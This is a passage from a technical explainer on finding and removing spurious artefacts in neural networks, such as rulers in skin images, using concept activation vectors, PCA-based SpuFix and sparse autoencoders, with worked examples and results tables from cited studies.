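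The classifier gives the second neuron a negative weight because that neuron measures skin tone, and subtracting it removes most of the variation in skin tone from the score. If all the variation follows a normal distribution, the classifier CAV separates the groups with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the pattern CAV. But the negative weight doesn't mean that rulers lower the second neuron's activation. If the rest of the network used only the second neuron, the network's output would not depend on rulers. Moving the activations along the classifier CAV would still change the output, which could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the network relies on rulers.

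The pattern CAV recovers the true direction only on average. Its second entry should be zero, but with ten images in each group it has a standard deviation of 0.47, because one group may by chance include more dark skin than the other. A thousand images per group would reduce this to 0.047. With either method, a direction based on a handful of images is therefore only a first estimate.

Classifier CAVs are also sensitive to the scale of the neurons. Suppose an artefact raises two neurons equally and a logistic regression correctly gives both a weight of 1. If the first neuron's values become ten times larger, the artefact's direction becomes (10, 1). The regression's weights become (0.1, 1), since a smaller weight now has the same effect, and they point 79 degrees away from the artefact's direction. The pattern CAV also becomes (10, 1), matching the artefact's direction. Putting all neurons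 on the same scale before fitting reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip this step.

### Why the classes must not be mixed

The pattern CAV ignores skin tone only because skin tone is unrelated to rulers. It can't ignore a feature that is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose the second neuron now responds to irregular borders, a valid sign of melanoma, and rises by 1 when they are present. If clinicians mostly photograph melanomas with a ruler, 90% of the ruler images might have irregular borders, compared with 10% of the rest. The difference between the group means is then

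$$h^{\text{pat}} = (1,\ 0.9 - 0.1) = (1,\ 0.8)$$

This direction is about 39 degrees from the true one, so using it to suppress rulers would also suppress evidence of melanoma. A classifier CAV would be wrong too. For example, the linear discriminant would be about 23 degrees off if the only other variation were the independent noise.

Taking both groups from the melanoma class removes most of the problem, because irregular borders should then be about equally common with and without a ruler. But if clinicians lay rulers mainly beside large melanomas, a CAV fitted within the class will still partly encode size. Inserting the artefact into one copy of each image avoids this, provided the inserted artefact looks like the real one.

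### How closely the fitted directions match the true one

To measure alignment, Pahde and colleagues needed artefacts whose effect they could calculate. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, in which a single body part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, defined each class. For every test image, they computed how the activations changed when they added the artefact or body part. They then calculated the cosine similarity between this change and the CAV and averaged it over the images.

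In a VGG16 network, the pattern CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's CAV in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The SVM was better at separating the groups, as in the worked example. Rescaling the neurons brought the classifier CAVs closer to the true direction, but the pattern CAV was still closer. For the timestamp, the pattern CAV gave its largest weights to neurons that responded to the timestamp, while the SVM's CAV also gave large weights to unrelated neurons.

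This measure somewhat favours the pattern CAV, because the average change in activations from adding an artefact is very close to a difference between means, which is what the pattern CAV estimates. Whether the better alignment helps in practice matters more, so the group used each CAV to correct the networks. They trained each network further with a penalty on how strongly its output changed along the CAV. The table gives VGG16's accuracy, in percent, on clean test images and on test images that all contained the artefact.

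| Direction penalised | Bone age, clean | Bone age, brightened | Skin lesions, clean | Skin lesions, timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 50 | 82 | 28 |
| Logistic regression CAV | 72 | 63 | 82 | 37 |
| SVM CAV | 69 | 70 | 81 | 36 |
| Pattern CAV | 78 | 75 | 80 | 69 |

The difference is largest for the timestamp, where the classifier CAVs barely helped. The pattern CAV wasn't always better, though. In ResNet18, it gave 67% on brightened X-rays while the logistic regression CAV gave 74%, possibly because other useful signals correlated with the artefact's direction. With real band-aids, all the CAVs gave similar accuracy on ResNet18, whose predictions hardly depended on band-aids.

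A pattern CAV is therefore usually better for changing a model or testing how its output responds to the artefact, while a classifier CAV is usually better for deciding whether an image contains the artefact.

### Finding more images and correcting the labels

For *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues used SVM CAVs to find images with an artefact that nobody had labelled. They gave each image a score by projecting its activations onto the CAV:

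$$s(x) = h^\top a_l(x)$$

A high score suggests that the image contains the artefact, so someone labelling a dataset can inspect the highest-scoring images first instead of going through all of them.

A researcher can improve the labels and the CAV together in rounds. The initial labels might come from a SpRAy cluster. The researcher fits a CAV to them, uses it to score the images labelled as free of the artefact, and inspects those with the highest scores. The researcher then relabels any that contain the artefact and fits the CAV again. The process ends when a round changes no labels.

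This turned up real labelling errors. Among skin images without a ruler label and chest X-rays without a pacemaker label, the examples shown from around the 99th percentile of scores did contain the artefact. One skin image with a high score for pen marks had barely visible ink. However, inspecting only high scores won't reveal images that the CAV misses. If all the initial examples show white rulers, the CAV may give low scores to transparent ones, and every later round would miss them too. Checking a random sample of low-scoring images would be a sensible precaution.

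The same method works with relevances instead of activations. Because relevance depends on the class, this version can leave alone the images in which the concept is valid evidence.

### Directions compared with single neurons

The ranking also allows a direct comparison between CAVs and single neurons. The group used validation images to choose the best neuron in each layer, then ranked unseen test images by its activation. They did the same with the CAV. The artefacts included rulers in skin images, the brightness artefact that SpRAy had detected, and pacemakers in chest X-rays, which are more common in patients with enlarged hearts.

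The table gives average precision, which is high when most of the top-ranked images contain the artefact. It suits rare artefacts better than AUC, because a ranking can have a high AUC and still put many images without the artefact near the top. Each cell gives the CAV's result followed by the best neuron's.

| Layer | Ruler | Pacemaker | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.85 / 0.31 | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.97 / 0.04 |
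| VGG16, layer 7 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.98 / 0.04 |
| VGG16, layer 10 | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 0.12 |
| VGG16, layer 13 | 0.88 / 0.56 | 0.82 / 0.41 | 1.00 / 0.47 |
| ResNet50, block 1 | 0.87 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 1.00 / 0.73 |
| ResNet50, block 2 | 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.22 | 1.00 / 0.59 |
| ResNet50, block 3 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.83 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.92 |
| ResNet50, block 4 | 0.88 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.90 |

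Directions outperform single neurons most clearly on the brightness artefact. In the fourth layer of VGG16, the CAV ranked the images almost perfectly, while the best neuron had an AUC of only 0.56, barely better than chance. Brightening an image presumably changes many neurons slightly and none strongly. This may also be why the group could not see the brightness artefact on its map of neurons.

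The right layer depends on the artefact. Brightness and rulers are easy to detect at any depth, but early layers are poor at separating images with pacemakers from those without. These layers probably detect only the edges of the small device and its wires, which resemble the edges of ribs and other structures.

A single neuron sometimes detects an artefact better than a CAV does. In the last block of ResNet50, one neuron had an average precision of 0.95 for pacemaker images, against 0.77 for the CAV. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, one neuron reached 0.83 for an artificial timestamp, against 0.43 for the CAV. A single neuron is itself a direction, with a weight of 1 for that neuron and 0 for the others, so in both cases a better direction existed than the fitted one. The SVM missed it, perhaps because it fitted accidental differences between the training images in the many other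 neurons. It makes sense to check the best single neuron before relying on a CAV.

### Locating the artefact in the image

A CAV can also show where in an image the artefact is. The researcher multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight in the CAV and treats the result as the relevance of that neuron:

$$R_l(x) = a_l(x)\circ h$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so these relevances add up to the image's score. Relevance propagation then carries them back to the pixels, producing a heatmap of the parts of the image that raised the score for the artefact, regardless of what the network predicted. A standard thresholding method can turn the heatmap into a mask, which a researcher can use to cut the artefact out and paste it into other images.

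Pahde and colleagues measured the share of relevance inside the artefact's true outline, and the overlap between the mask and that outline as a fraction of their combined area. Their results for the timestamp in VGG16 show that a layer can be good for ranking but poor for locating the artefact.

| Layer | Ranking, average precision | Relevance inside the outline | Overlap of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
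| 4 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 13 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Layer 4 was the best of these layers for ranking images and the worst for locating the timestamp. A likely reason is that ranking needs only one number per image, which early channels for thin bright strokes can provide because their highest values are unusual when the image contains text. But those channels also respond to reflections and edges elsewhere, so the heatmap spreads beyond the timestamp. A middle layer may combine strokes into something closer to text, which keeps more of the relevance on the timestamp. In the last layers, each value covers a large part of the image, so the outline becomes less precise.

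The best layer for locating an artefact also depends on the artefact. For the black circle that the group had added to melanoma images, the earliest of the tested layers worked best in both VGG16 and ResNet50. The overlap was low everywhere, at most 0.16, because the networks responded to the edge of the circle but not to the black area outside it. The heatmaps may have correctly shown what the networks detected, but a mask based on them would leave most of the artefact in the image.

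### Correlated concepts

Taking images from one class doesn't help when the artefact correlates with another concept inside that class. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues show this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), using the CelebA photographs of faces. Beards and neckties often appear together in pictures of men, so their CAVs point in similar directions. When the researchers moved a face's encoding in an image generator along the CAV for "necktie", the new pictures gained a moustache and glasses as well as a tie.

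Their solution is to fit the CAVs for many concepts together and penalise any that are not at right angles:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}$ is the usual loss for pattern CAVs. Each row of $C$ is one CAV, scaled to a length of 1, so $CC^\top$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. It equals the identity matrix $I$ when all the CAVs are at right angles. The double bars with the subscript mean the sum of all squared entries, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers can also give more weight to pairs they want to separate.

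The example with mixed classes shows why this can work. The CAV for rulers was (1, 0.8). If half of the images contain a ruler, the same calculation gives (0.8, 1) as the CAV for irregular borders. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.98, so the penalty is large. Rotating both CAVs away from each other by the same angle until they are perpendicular gives the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

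In a VGG16 network trained on CelebA, values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 gave CAVs that were almost perfectly at right angles to each other and still separated images with and without each concept well. Larger values made the CAVs much worse at separating the images. Even with a suitable $\alpha$, the CAVs for some concepts got worse. In one experiment, the CAV for "pale skin" separated images better than before, but the CAV for "young" did so less well.

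To test the effect on an artefact, Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without one. Heatmaps from the ordinary CAV for the timestamp also highlighted the box, while those from the orthogonal CAV mostly highlighted the timestamp. When they subtracted the ordinary CAV's direction from the network's activations, accuracy dropped sharply on clean images and improved only slightly on images with the timestamp. When they used the orthogonal CAV instead, the network did well on both.

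The group used AUC to check that the CAVs still pointed in the right directions, but a CAV can separate images very well and still point the wrong way, as the worked example showed. The method also assumes that the true directions are at right angles. If the network really encodes two concepts 53 degrees apart, forcing them to 90 degrees by turning each equally would introduce an error of about 18 degrees in both. A layer with many more neurons than concepts in the fit has room for right angles, but the network's actual directions may not be at right angles.

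The method needs labels for the correlated concept as well as for the artefact. CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, whereas many medical datasets have none for valid features such as irregular borders.

### Artefacts that do not follow a line

Every CAV assumes that an artefact moves activations in roughly one direction. Suppose one scanner gives images a warm tint and another gives them a cool tint. A neuron might rise by 1 for warm images and fall by 1 for cool ones. If the artefact group contains equal numbers of both, the average change is zero, and so is the pattern CAV. A linear classifier fails too, because the untinted images lie between the two tinted groups.

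Concept activation regions replace the direction with a region. They use a radial kernel, a measure of similarity that falls as the distance between two sets of activations grows. An image can then count as tinted if its activations are close to those of known tinted images, whether warm or cool. But the artefact no longer has a single direction, so a researcher can't remove it by subtracting one vector. Fitting one CAV to each tint would be simpler in this example.

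A later layer may also make the artefact linearly separable. If one neuron in the next layer fires on warm-tinted images and another on cool-tinted images, their sum is positive for both tints and zero otherwise. A direction with equal weights on these two neurons would then separate tinted from untinted images, although no direction in the previous layer could.

### Directions that the network does not need

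As Rane and colleagues found with their microscope artefact, a CAV can also fit well when the network doesn't use the artefact. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make this a central objection to looking for features in activations. They argue that if a network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, treats two groups of inputs differently, some layer must separate the groups linearly. But a layer can separate the groups without the network treating them differently, because a later layer can give the difference zero weight, or its neurons can stay switched off for both groups.

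They use "spurious" in almost the opposite of its usual sense, to describe a feature that the network encodes but doesn't use. A ruler that changes the network's diagnosis would therefore not be spurious in their sense, although its correlation with the diagnosis is spurious in the usual sense.

They propose fitting directions to centroids instead of activations. A centroid summarises what a chosen part of the network does to an input:

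$$\mu(x) = J(x)^\top \mathbf 1$$

The matrix $J$ contains the derivative of every output of that part with respect to every input, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Each entry of $\mu$ therefore measures how a small change in one input affects the sum of the outputs. In a ReLU network, these derivatives change only when some neuron switches on or off.

Suppose a layer has one activation for colour, which is 0 for red and 1 for blue, and another for shape. If the next layer has a single neuron that switches on when the shape value exceeds 0.5, the centroid's colour entry is always zero, so a classifier can predict the colour from the activations but not from the centroids. If the next layer also has a neuron that switches on when the colour value exceeds 0.5, the colour entry is 1 for blue and 0 for red, so a classifier can predict the colour from the centroids too.

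Walker and colleagues tested this on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They gave each picture one of ten colours and varied how strongly colour correlated with clothing type. At each level of correlation they trained five networks, then fitted linear probes to predict the colour from the activations and from the centroids. When colour is unrelated to clothing type, the task does not require it, but a probe can still predict it from the activations. They report that this happens less with centroids.

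The centroid formula implies that a probe can fail on centroids even when the network uses the artefact. If the chosen part of the network is purely linear, as the final layer often is, the derivatives are the same for every input, so the centroids contain no information about colour even if the output depends on it. Effects can also cancel, for example if colour raises one class score and lowers another by the same amount. When colour correlates with the type of clothing, a probe may succeed by inferring the colour from the clothing.

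### Traces of cameras and image compression

All the methods for fitting a direction need labels, and a person can label artefacts such as rulers or band-aids by eye. Some artefacts are invisible, but the image files may record them. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (*Invisible Shortcuts*, 2026) studied traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. They used the camera model, exposure time and other settings stored with photographs as labels. For JPEG compression and resizing, they processed the images themselves, so they knew each image's correct label.

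They trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from a frozen network's output features. To check whether the traces also interfered with recognising objects, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar training images. In one case, they gave each test image the same compression as the training images of its own class and compressed those of other classes differently. In the other, they gave it the same compression as the other classes. If compression has no effect, recognition should be equally accurate in both cases, so they measured interference as the difference in accuracy.

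Networks trained on the full version of ImageNet, which has about 21,000 classes, encoded more of these traces than networks trained on the 1,000-class version, and the traces interfered more with recognition. Compression and class were also slightly more strongly correlated in the larger dataset (0.067 against 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). Because the training methods also differed in minor ways, the group ran a controlled experiment.

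They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one to each class of the smaller ImageNet. They then trained ResNet50 networks on versions in which a chosen share of images were compressed with their class's setting and the rest with a random one. When all the settings were random, a linear classifier could predict the compression only slightly better than chance. As the correlation between class and setting grew, the prediction became more accurate and the interference increased. Training on randomly compressed images also makes a network less sensitive to compression, which may account for part of the result at zero correlation but can't easily explain the steady rise.

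The two measures sometimes gave different results. The group made three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs from the web, one each with a strong, natural and weak correlation between camera settings and caption topic. Networks trained on the strongly correlated set showed more interference, but the linear classifier's accuracy followed no clear pattern. A direction's accuracy at predicting an artefact is therefore a poor guide to how much the artefact affects the network.

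The controlled experiment also showed that these traces overlap. Strengthening the correlation with JPEG compression made resizing, camera make and aperture easier to predict too. When Stojnić and colleagues trained a linear layer to remove JPEG information from the features of existing networks, sensitivity to traces the training had not targeted also fell. A CAV for one hospital's scanner could therefore pick up general signs of compression or sharpening, unless the images without the artefact have gone through the same processing.

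## Finding directions without artefact labels

Fitting a CAV requires examples labelled as containing the artefact. Researchers without such labels can split a layer's activations into many directions and then look for an artefact among them. They don't have to name the artefact in advance, but they still need a person's judgement or a label to identify the right direction.

### What each constraint assumes

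Matrix factorisation approximates the activation matrix $A$, which again has one row per image, as a product:

$$A \approx ZD$$

Each row of $D$ is a direction, and each row of $Z$ gives the amount of every direction in one image. The product $ZD$ alone doesn't determine the directions, because for any invertible matrix $M$, the pair $ZM$ and $M^{-1}D$ fits the data just as well. Every method therefore adds a constraint, which is an assumption about how networks store concepts.

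In an example layer with two neurons, a ruler adds (1, 0) to the activations and ink adds (0.6, 0.8), so the two directions are 53 degrees apart. Each artefact appears in half of the images, independently of the other.

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires its directions to be at right angles to each other and orders them by how much the data vary along them. Here it returns (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). Images with either artefact score high on the first direction, which lies 27 degrees from both true directions. The second distinguishes rulers from ink. Neither isolates rulers, because the true directions aren't at right angles.

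Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in $Z$ or $D$. This suits layers that end in a ReLU, whose outputs are never negative, but it assumes that an artefact only raises activations. In the example, it finds the ruler's direction exactly. For ink, it could return the true direction, (0, 1), or any direction between them, because an ink image also equals 0.6 of (1, 0) plus 0.8 of (0, 1). If it returned (0, 1), every image with ink would appear to contain some ruler.

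Sparse methods are designed to describe each image with few directions, often by penalising the sum of the amounts used. The true directions describe the ink image with a total of 1, while the alternative gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the true directions have the lower penalty. This works because most images contain only a few of the possible concepts.

### Principal components within a class

PCA can still find artefacts if the analyst applies it to one class at a time. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They looked for harmful spurious features, meaning features that can trigger a class prediction when the class object isn't in the picture.

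They used the layer before the output of a robust ResNet50 with 2,048 neurons. For class $k$, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its weight on the class score:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k\circ a(x)$$

The entries of $\psi_k$ add up to the class score, apart from a constant. PCA on the training images of the class then gives directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and each direction contributes

$$\alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf 1\cdot v_l)\,\big((\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k)\cdot v_l\big)$$

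to the score. Here $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The contributions of all the directions, plus the average score of the class, add up to the score of the image.

Suppose one neuron detects hummingbirds and another detects bird feeders. Every training image contains a hummingbird, and 20% also contain a feeder. The bird adds 3 to the "hummingbird" score and a feeder adds 5, so the class average is (3, 1). Only the second neuron's contribution varies between images, so PCA returns the feeder's direction. Relative to the class average, the contribution along this direction is 5 − 1 = 4 for images with a feeder and −1 for images without one.

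The method would fail if every training image had a feeder. The second neuron would not vary either, so the feeder would become part of the average and no component would represent it. The method therefore suits artefacts that appear in only some of a class's images. In ImageNet, about 15% of the hummingbird images show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one.

### From 2,048 components to ten

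PCA gives up to 2,048 components per class, so Neuhaus and colleagues narrowed them down automatically. They kept the 128 components with the most variance and generated an image for each, starting from plain grey and changing it to increase $\alpha_l$. They then selected the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. If a generated picture of a feeder gets a high "hummingbird" score, the feeder alone may be enough to trigger the prediction.

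The network has to be robust for this step, because optimising an image for an ordinary network produces meaningless noise. Geirhos and colleagues showed that generated images can be misleading, so the labeller also saw the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, each with a heatmap. A component counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five training images showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly missed the class object.

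One machine learning researcher labelled each class in about 45 seconds, so all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. This gave 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and removed any they disagreed with, which left 322 in 233 classes.

Singla and colleagues had found about twice as many by judging the top five neurons for each class, but their criteria were looser because a feature didn't have to trigger the prediction alone. Neuhaus and colleagues also applied PCA to the robust network from that work. For hummingbirds, the top five neurons responded to similar groups of images and missed the feeder, while the top five components covered more varied groups. Neurons with a high average contribution tend to detect what most images of the class share, whereas principal components describe how the images differ.

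### Testing the features on real pictures

To test whether the features were harmful, the group looked for real photographs that contained the feature but not the class object. They ranked the nine million OpenImages pictures by $\alpha_l$ and examined the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a picture only if three ordinary networks made the same mistake. In the examples they illustrate, the number of pictures left ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car".

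The networks classified graffiti as freight cars, eucalyptus leaves as koalas, and feeders as hummingbirds. Ordinary test accuracy can't reveal such errors, because the test set contains no class for graffiti. Other errors show up in tests. For example, networks label many fountains as fireboats because water jets appear more often with fireboats than with fountains in the training data. The networks even labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although bees have their own class.

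The group then built a benchmark, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 features. A network's score is the AUC for separating these pictures from real test images of the class by the probability it assigns to that class. A score of 1 means that no picture of the feature gets a higher probability than any of the real test images. The group included only pictures that had fooled at least two of four networks, so the benchmark probably exaggerates how often those four make such mistakes.

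### SpuFix

Once someone has labelled a component as spurious, the SpuFix method removes its positive contribution from the class score:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

$S_k$ is the set of spurious components for the class. The method needs no retraining and no labels for individual images.

In the hummingbird example, a picture of a feeder without a bird has a score of 5, all of it from the feeder. SpuFix removes only the part of the feeder's contribution that exceeds the class average. That average is 1, so SpuFix removes 4 and lowers the score to 1. If 80% of the training images had feeders, the average would be 4, and SpuFix would remove only 1. The correction is therefore weakest for the most common artefacts.

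To correct a different network, the group looks for the matching direction in that network's own weighted activations $\tilde\psi_k$:

$$b_l \propto \sum_{s}\big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l(x_s)$$

The sum is over the training images of the class. This is the same covariance that defines a pattern CAV, except that the component's contribution replaces the label, so the robust network in effect supplies the labels for the other network.

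| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spurious score before | Spurious score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on larger ImageNet | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B, first trained on larger ImageNet | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

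SpuFix helped the robust network considerably, but the gains for other networks were small. Pretraining ConvNeXt-L on the larger ImageNet raised its score by 0.107, compared with 0.016 from SpuFix. The larger dataset has separate classes for objects such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, which trains the network to distinguish them from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. Neuhaus and colleagues still found strong reliance on the spurious feature in some classes, including "flagpole" and "bookshop".

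The robust network's accuracy drops partly because the correction works. Cropping has removed the object from some test images of classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", and the network could classify these images correctly only by using the background.

### Sparse autoencoders

PCA can't return more directions than the layer has neurons. If a network stores three concepts in two neurons, as in the earlier example of superposition, PCA misses at least one of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit by learning an overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than the layer has neurons.

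The SAE is a small auxiliary network. Its encoder turns the activations $a$ into a long list of latents $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_E\,a + b_E),\qquad \hat a = W_D\,z + b_D$$

$$\mathcal L = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' values. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one latent. Its length is fixed at 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the latents smaller and the directions longer. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep only the $k$ largest latents for each input.

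In the example with rulers and ink, the decoder would contain the true directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder needs different weights, such as (1, −0.75) for the ruler latent, which give 1 for a ruler and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for ink. The encoder weights are like a classifier CAV, which detects the artefact, and the decoder direction is like a pattern CAV, which describes what the artefact adds. The decoder direction is therefore the right one to compare with a pattern CAV.

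The hope is that an artefact gets its own latent, because describing a ruler with one latent incurs a smaller penalty than describing it with several. But penalising active latents does not always produce one latent per concept. For example, if every image with a ruler also has ink, the two together add (1.6, 0.8). Separate latents incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent along the combined direction incurs 1.79, so the SAE will merge them.

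A large dictionary could even contain one latent for rulers, one for ink and one for both together. The ruler latent would then not fire on images that contain both. Feature absorption is a related problem, which occurs when one concept implies another. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of such words and miss the rest because more specific latents cover them. Switching off the obvious latent would leave part of the concept in place.

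SAEs therefore assume that concepts add up linearly and that each input contains only a few of them. The SAE's training data must also contain the artefact, sometimes without the features that usually accompany it. An SAE trained on images without rulers gets no training signal to learn a latent for them. Even if the SAE learns the right latent, someone has to find it among thousands.

### Removing latents from CLIP

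In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents can isolate an artefact in CLIP. CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes a vector of 768 numbers for each patch through 12 layers. The researchers trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on these vectors at each layer. CLIP classified images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes.

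The SAEs needed no artefact labels, but finding the relevant latents did. The group divided the training images into those with the artefact, $D_A$, and those without it, $D_{\bar A}$. They then selected every latent $j$ that was more active on average when the artefact was present:

$$F = \Big\{\,j : \operatorname{mean}_{D_A}(z_j) > \operatorname{mean}_{D_{\bar A}}(z_j) + \tau\,\Big\}$$

They tried thresholds $\tau$ from 0.000001 to 1, set the selected latents to zero in one layer at a time, and used validation images to choose a threshold. Their strict rule was to choose the threshold that gave the best overall and worst-group accuracy. Their relaxed rule was to prioritise the worst group and allow accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4%.

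On CelebA, the task was to classify gender, with blond hair as the artefact. On Waterbirds, the artefact was the background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the standard SAE, trained on ImageNet. Unmodified CLIP scored 77.78% on CelebA and 22.43% on Waterbirds.

| Layer | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.89 | 78.89 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
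| 1 | 77.78 | 80.56 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| 2 | 77.78 | 82.78 | 24.61 | 24.61 |
| 3 | 78.33 | 83.33 | 24.14 | 33.96 |
| 4 | 78.33 | 79.44 | 23.21 | 27.73 |
| 5 | 78.89 | 80.56 | 22.74 | 36.60 |
| 6 | 79.44 | 81.11 | 22.43 | 33.18 |
| 7 | 80.56 | 80.56 | 22.43 | 28.66 |
| 8 | 80.56 | 82.78 | 22.43 | 24.92 |
| 9 | 78.89 | 86.67 | 22.74 | 22.74 |
| 10 | 80.00 | 80.00 | 22.43 | 22.27 |
| 11 | 80.56 | 83.33 | 22.43 | 23.83 |

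With other types of SAE, the best strict result on CelebA was 81.11%, at layers 7 and 8. Removing random latents left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, so the selected latents carried relevant information. Applying the same rule to CLIP's own neurons gave at most 80.56% on CelebA and no change on Waterbirds. This supports the idea that latents separate concepts more cleanly than neurons do.

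But the strict gains are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 test images, so the rise from 77.78% to 81.11% would amount to six images. The researchers also highlighted the best result from 12 layers and several types of SAE, which makes a lucky result more likely. The relaxed gain on Waterbirds is larger, about 90 images out of 642, but most waterbirds on land were still misclassified.

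Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers, before they become entangled with other features, while localised features such as hair are easier to separate in later layers. The best layers are consistent with this, but which layer is best also depends on the rule and the type of SAE.

SAEs trained only on Waterbirds did worse than those trained on ImageNet. Under the strict rule, they made no difference at any layer. Waterbirds is small and may not offer enough variety for an SAE to learn separate latents for the background.

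The method did better against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. These attacks resemble the problem of watermarks and hospital tags, but researchers can add the text themselves, so they don't need to label images by hand. The group selected latents that were more active on images with added text, then included others with similar directions. Removing 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary, from the last layer raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

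Most latents have little specific effect on CLIP's output when changed one at a time. The group set each of 12,000 last-layer latents to a very high value and measured how strongly and specifically the output changed. Only 1,322 passed the threshold. A latent that fires reliably on an artefact may therefore have little influence on its own.

### The spurious correlation removal score

Karvonen and colleagues developed a score for how well an SAE isolates an unwanted concept. It automates SHIFT, a method in which a person chooses the latents to remove. The test uses a language model's activations on short biographies labelled with the subject's profession and gender.

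For one pair of professions, the researchers train a linear classifier on a biased set that contains only male professors and female nurses. The classifier can then predict the profession from gender. They train a second classifier to predict gender and use it to find the latents that contribute most to that prediction. They set these latents to zero and test the first classifier on a balanced set that contains all four combinations. The score is the share of the possible gain that this recovers:

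$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before removing the latents, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is the accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession without the bias. If these are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, the score is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. A negative score means removing the latents made the classifier worse.

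SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the researchers add the reconstruction error back after removing the latents. This ensures that removing the latents is the only change. Any information about gender in the error remains and lowers the score. The score is for a classifier that the researchers trained on the activations, so it doesn't show whether the language model itself uses gender in its answers.

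In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, and usually removed 20 latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of detail, scored highest. Such hierarchical designs led by 30% to 40% on this score and on feature absorption. They were slightly worse than some other designs at reconstructing activations, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee clean separation. Their advantage on this score disappeared on the even smaller Pythia-160M, possibly because that model represents professions and demographic groups less clearly.

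Larger dictionaries scored worse for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a large dictionary splits a broad concept such as gender into many narrow latents, so removing 20 leaves the rest. But the trend also appeared when they removed more latents.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports much lower scores on Pythia-70M. It compares one large SAE with two ways of combining eight smaller ones that have the same total number of latents. The first trains all eight on the same data from different starting weights. The second trains them in sequence, each on the reconstruction error left by the previous ones. The table gives the scores after removing 20 latents.

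| Dictionary | Professor, nurse | Architect, journalist | Surgeon, psychologist | Attorney, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
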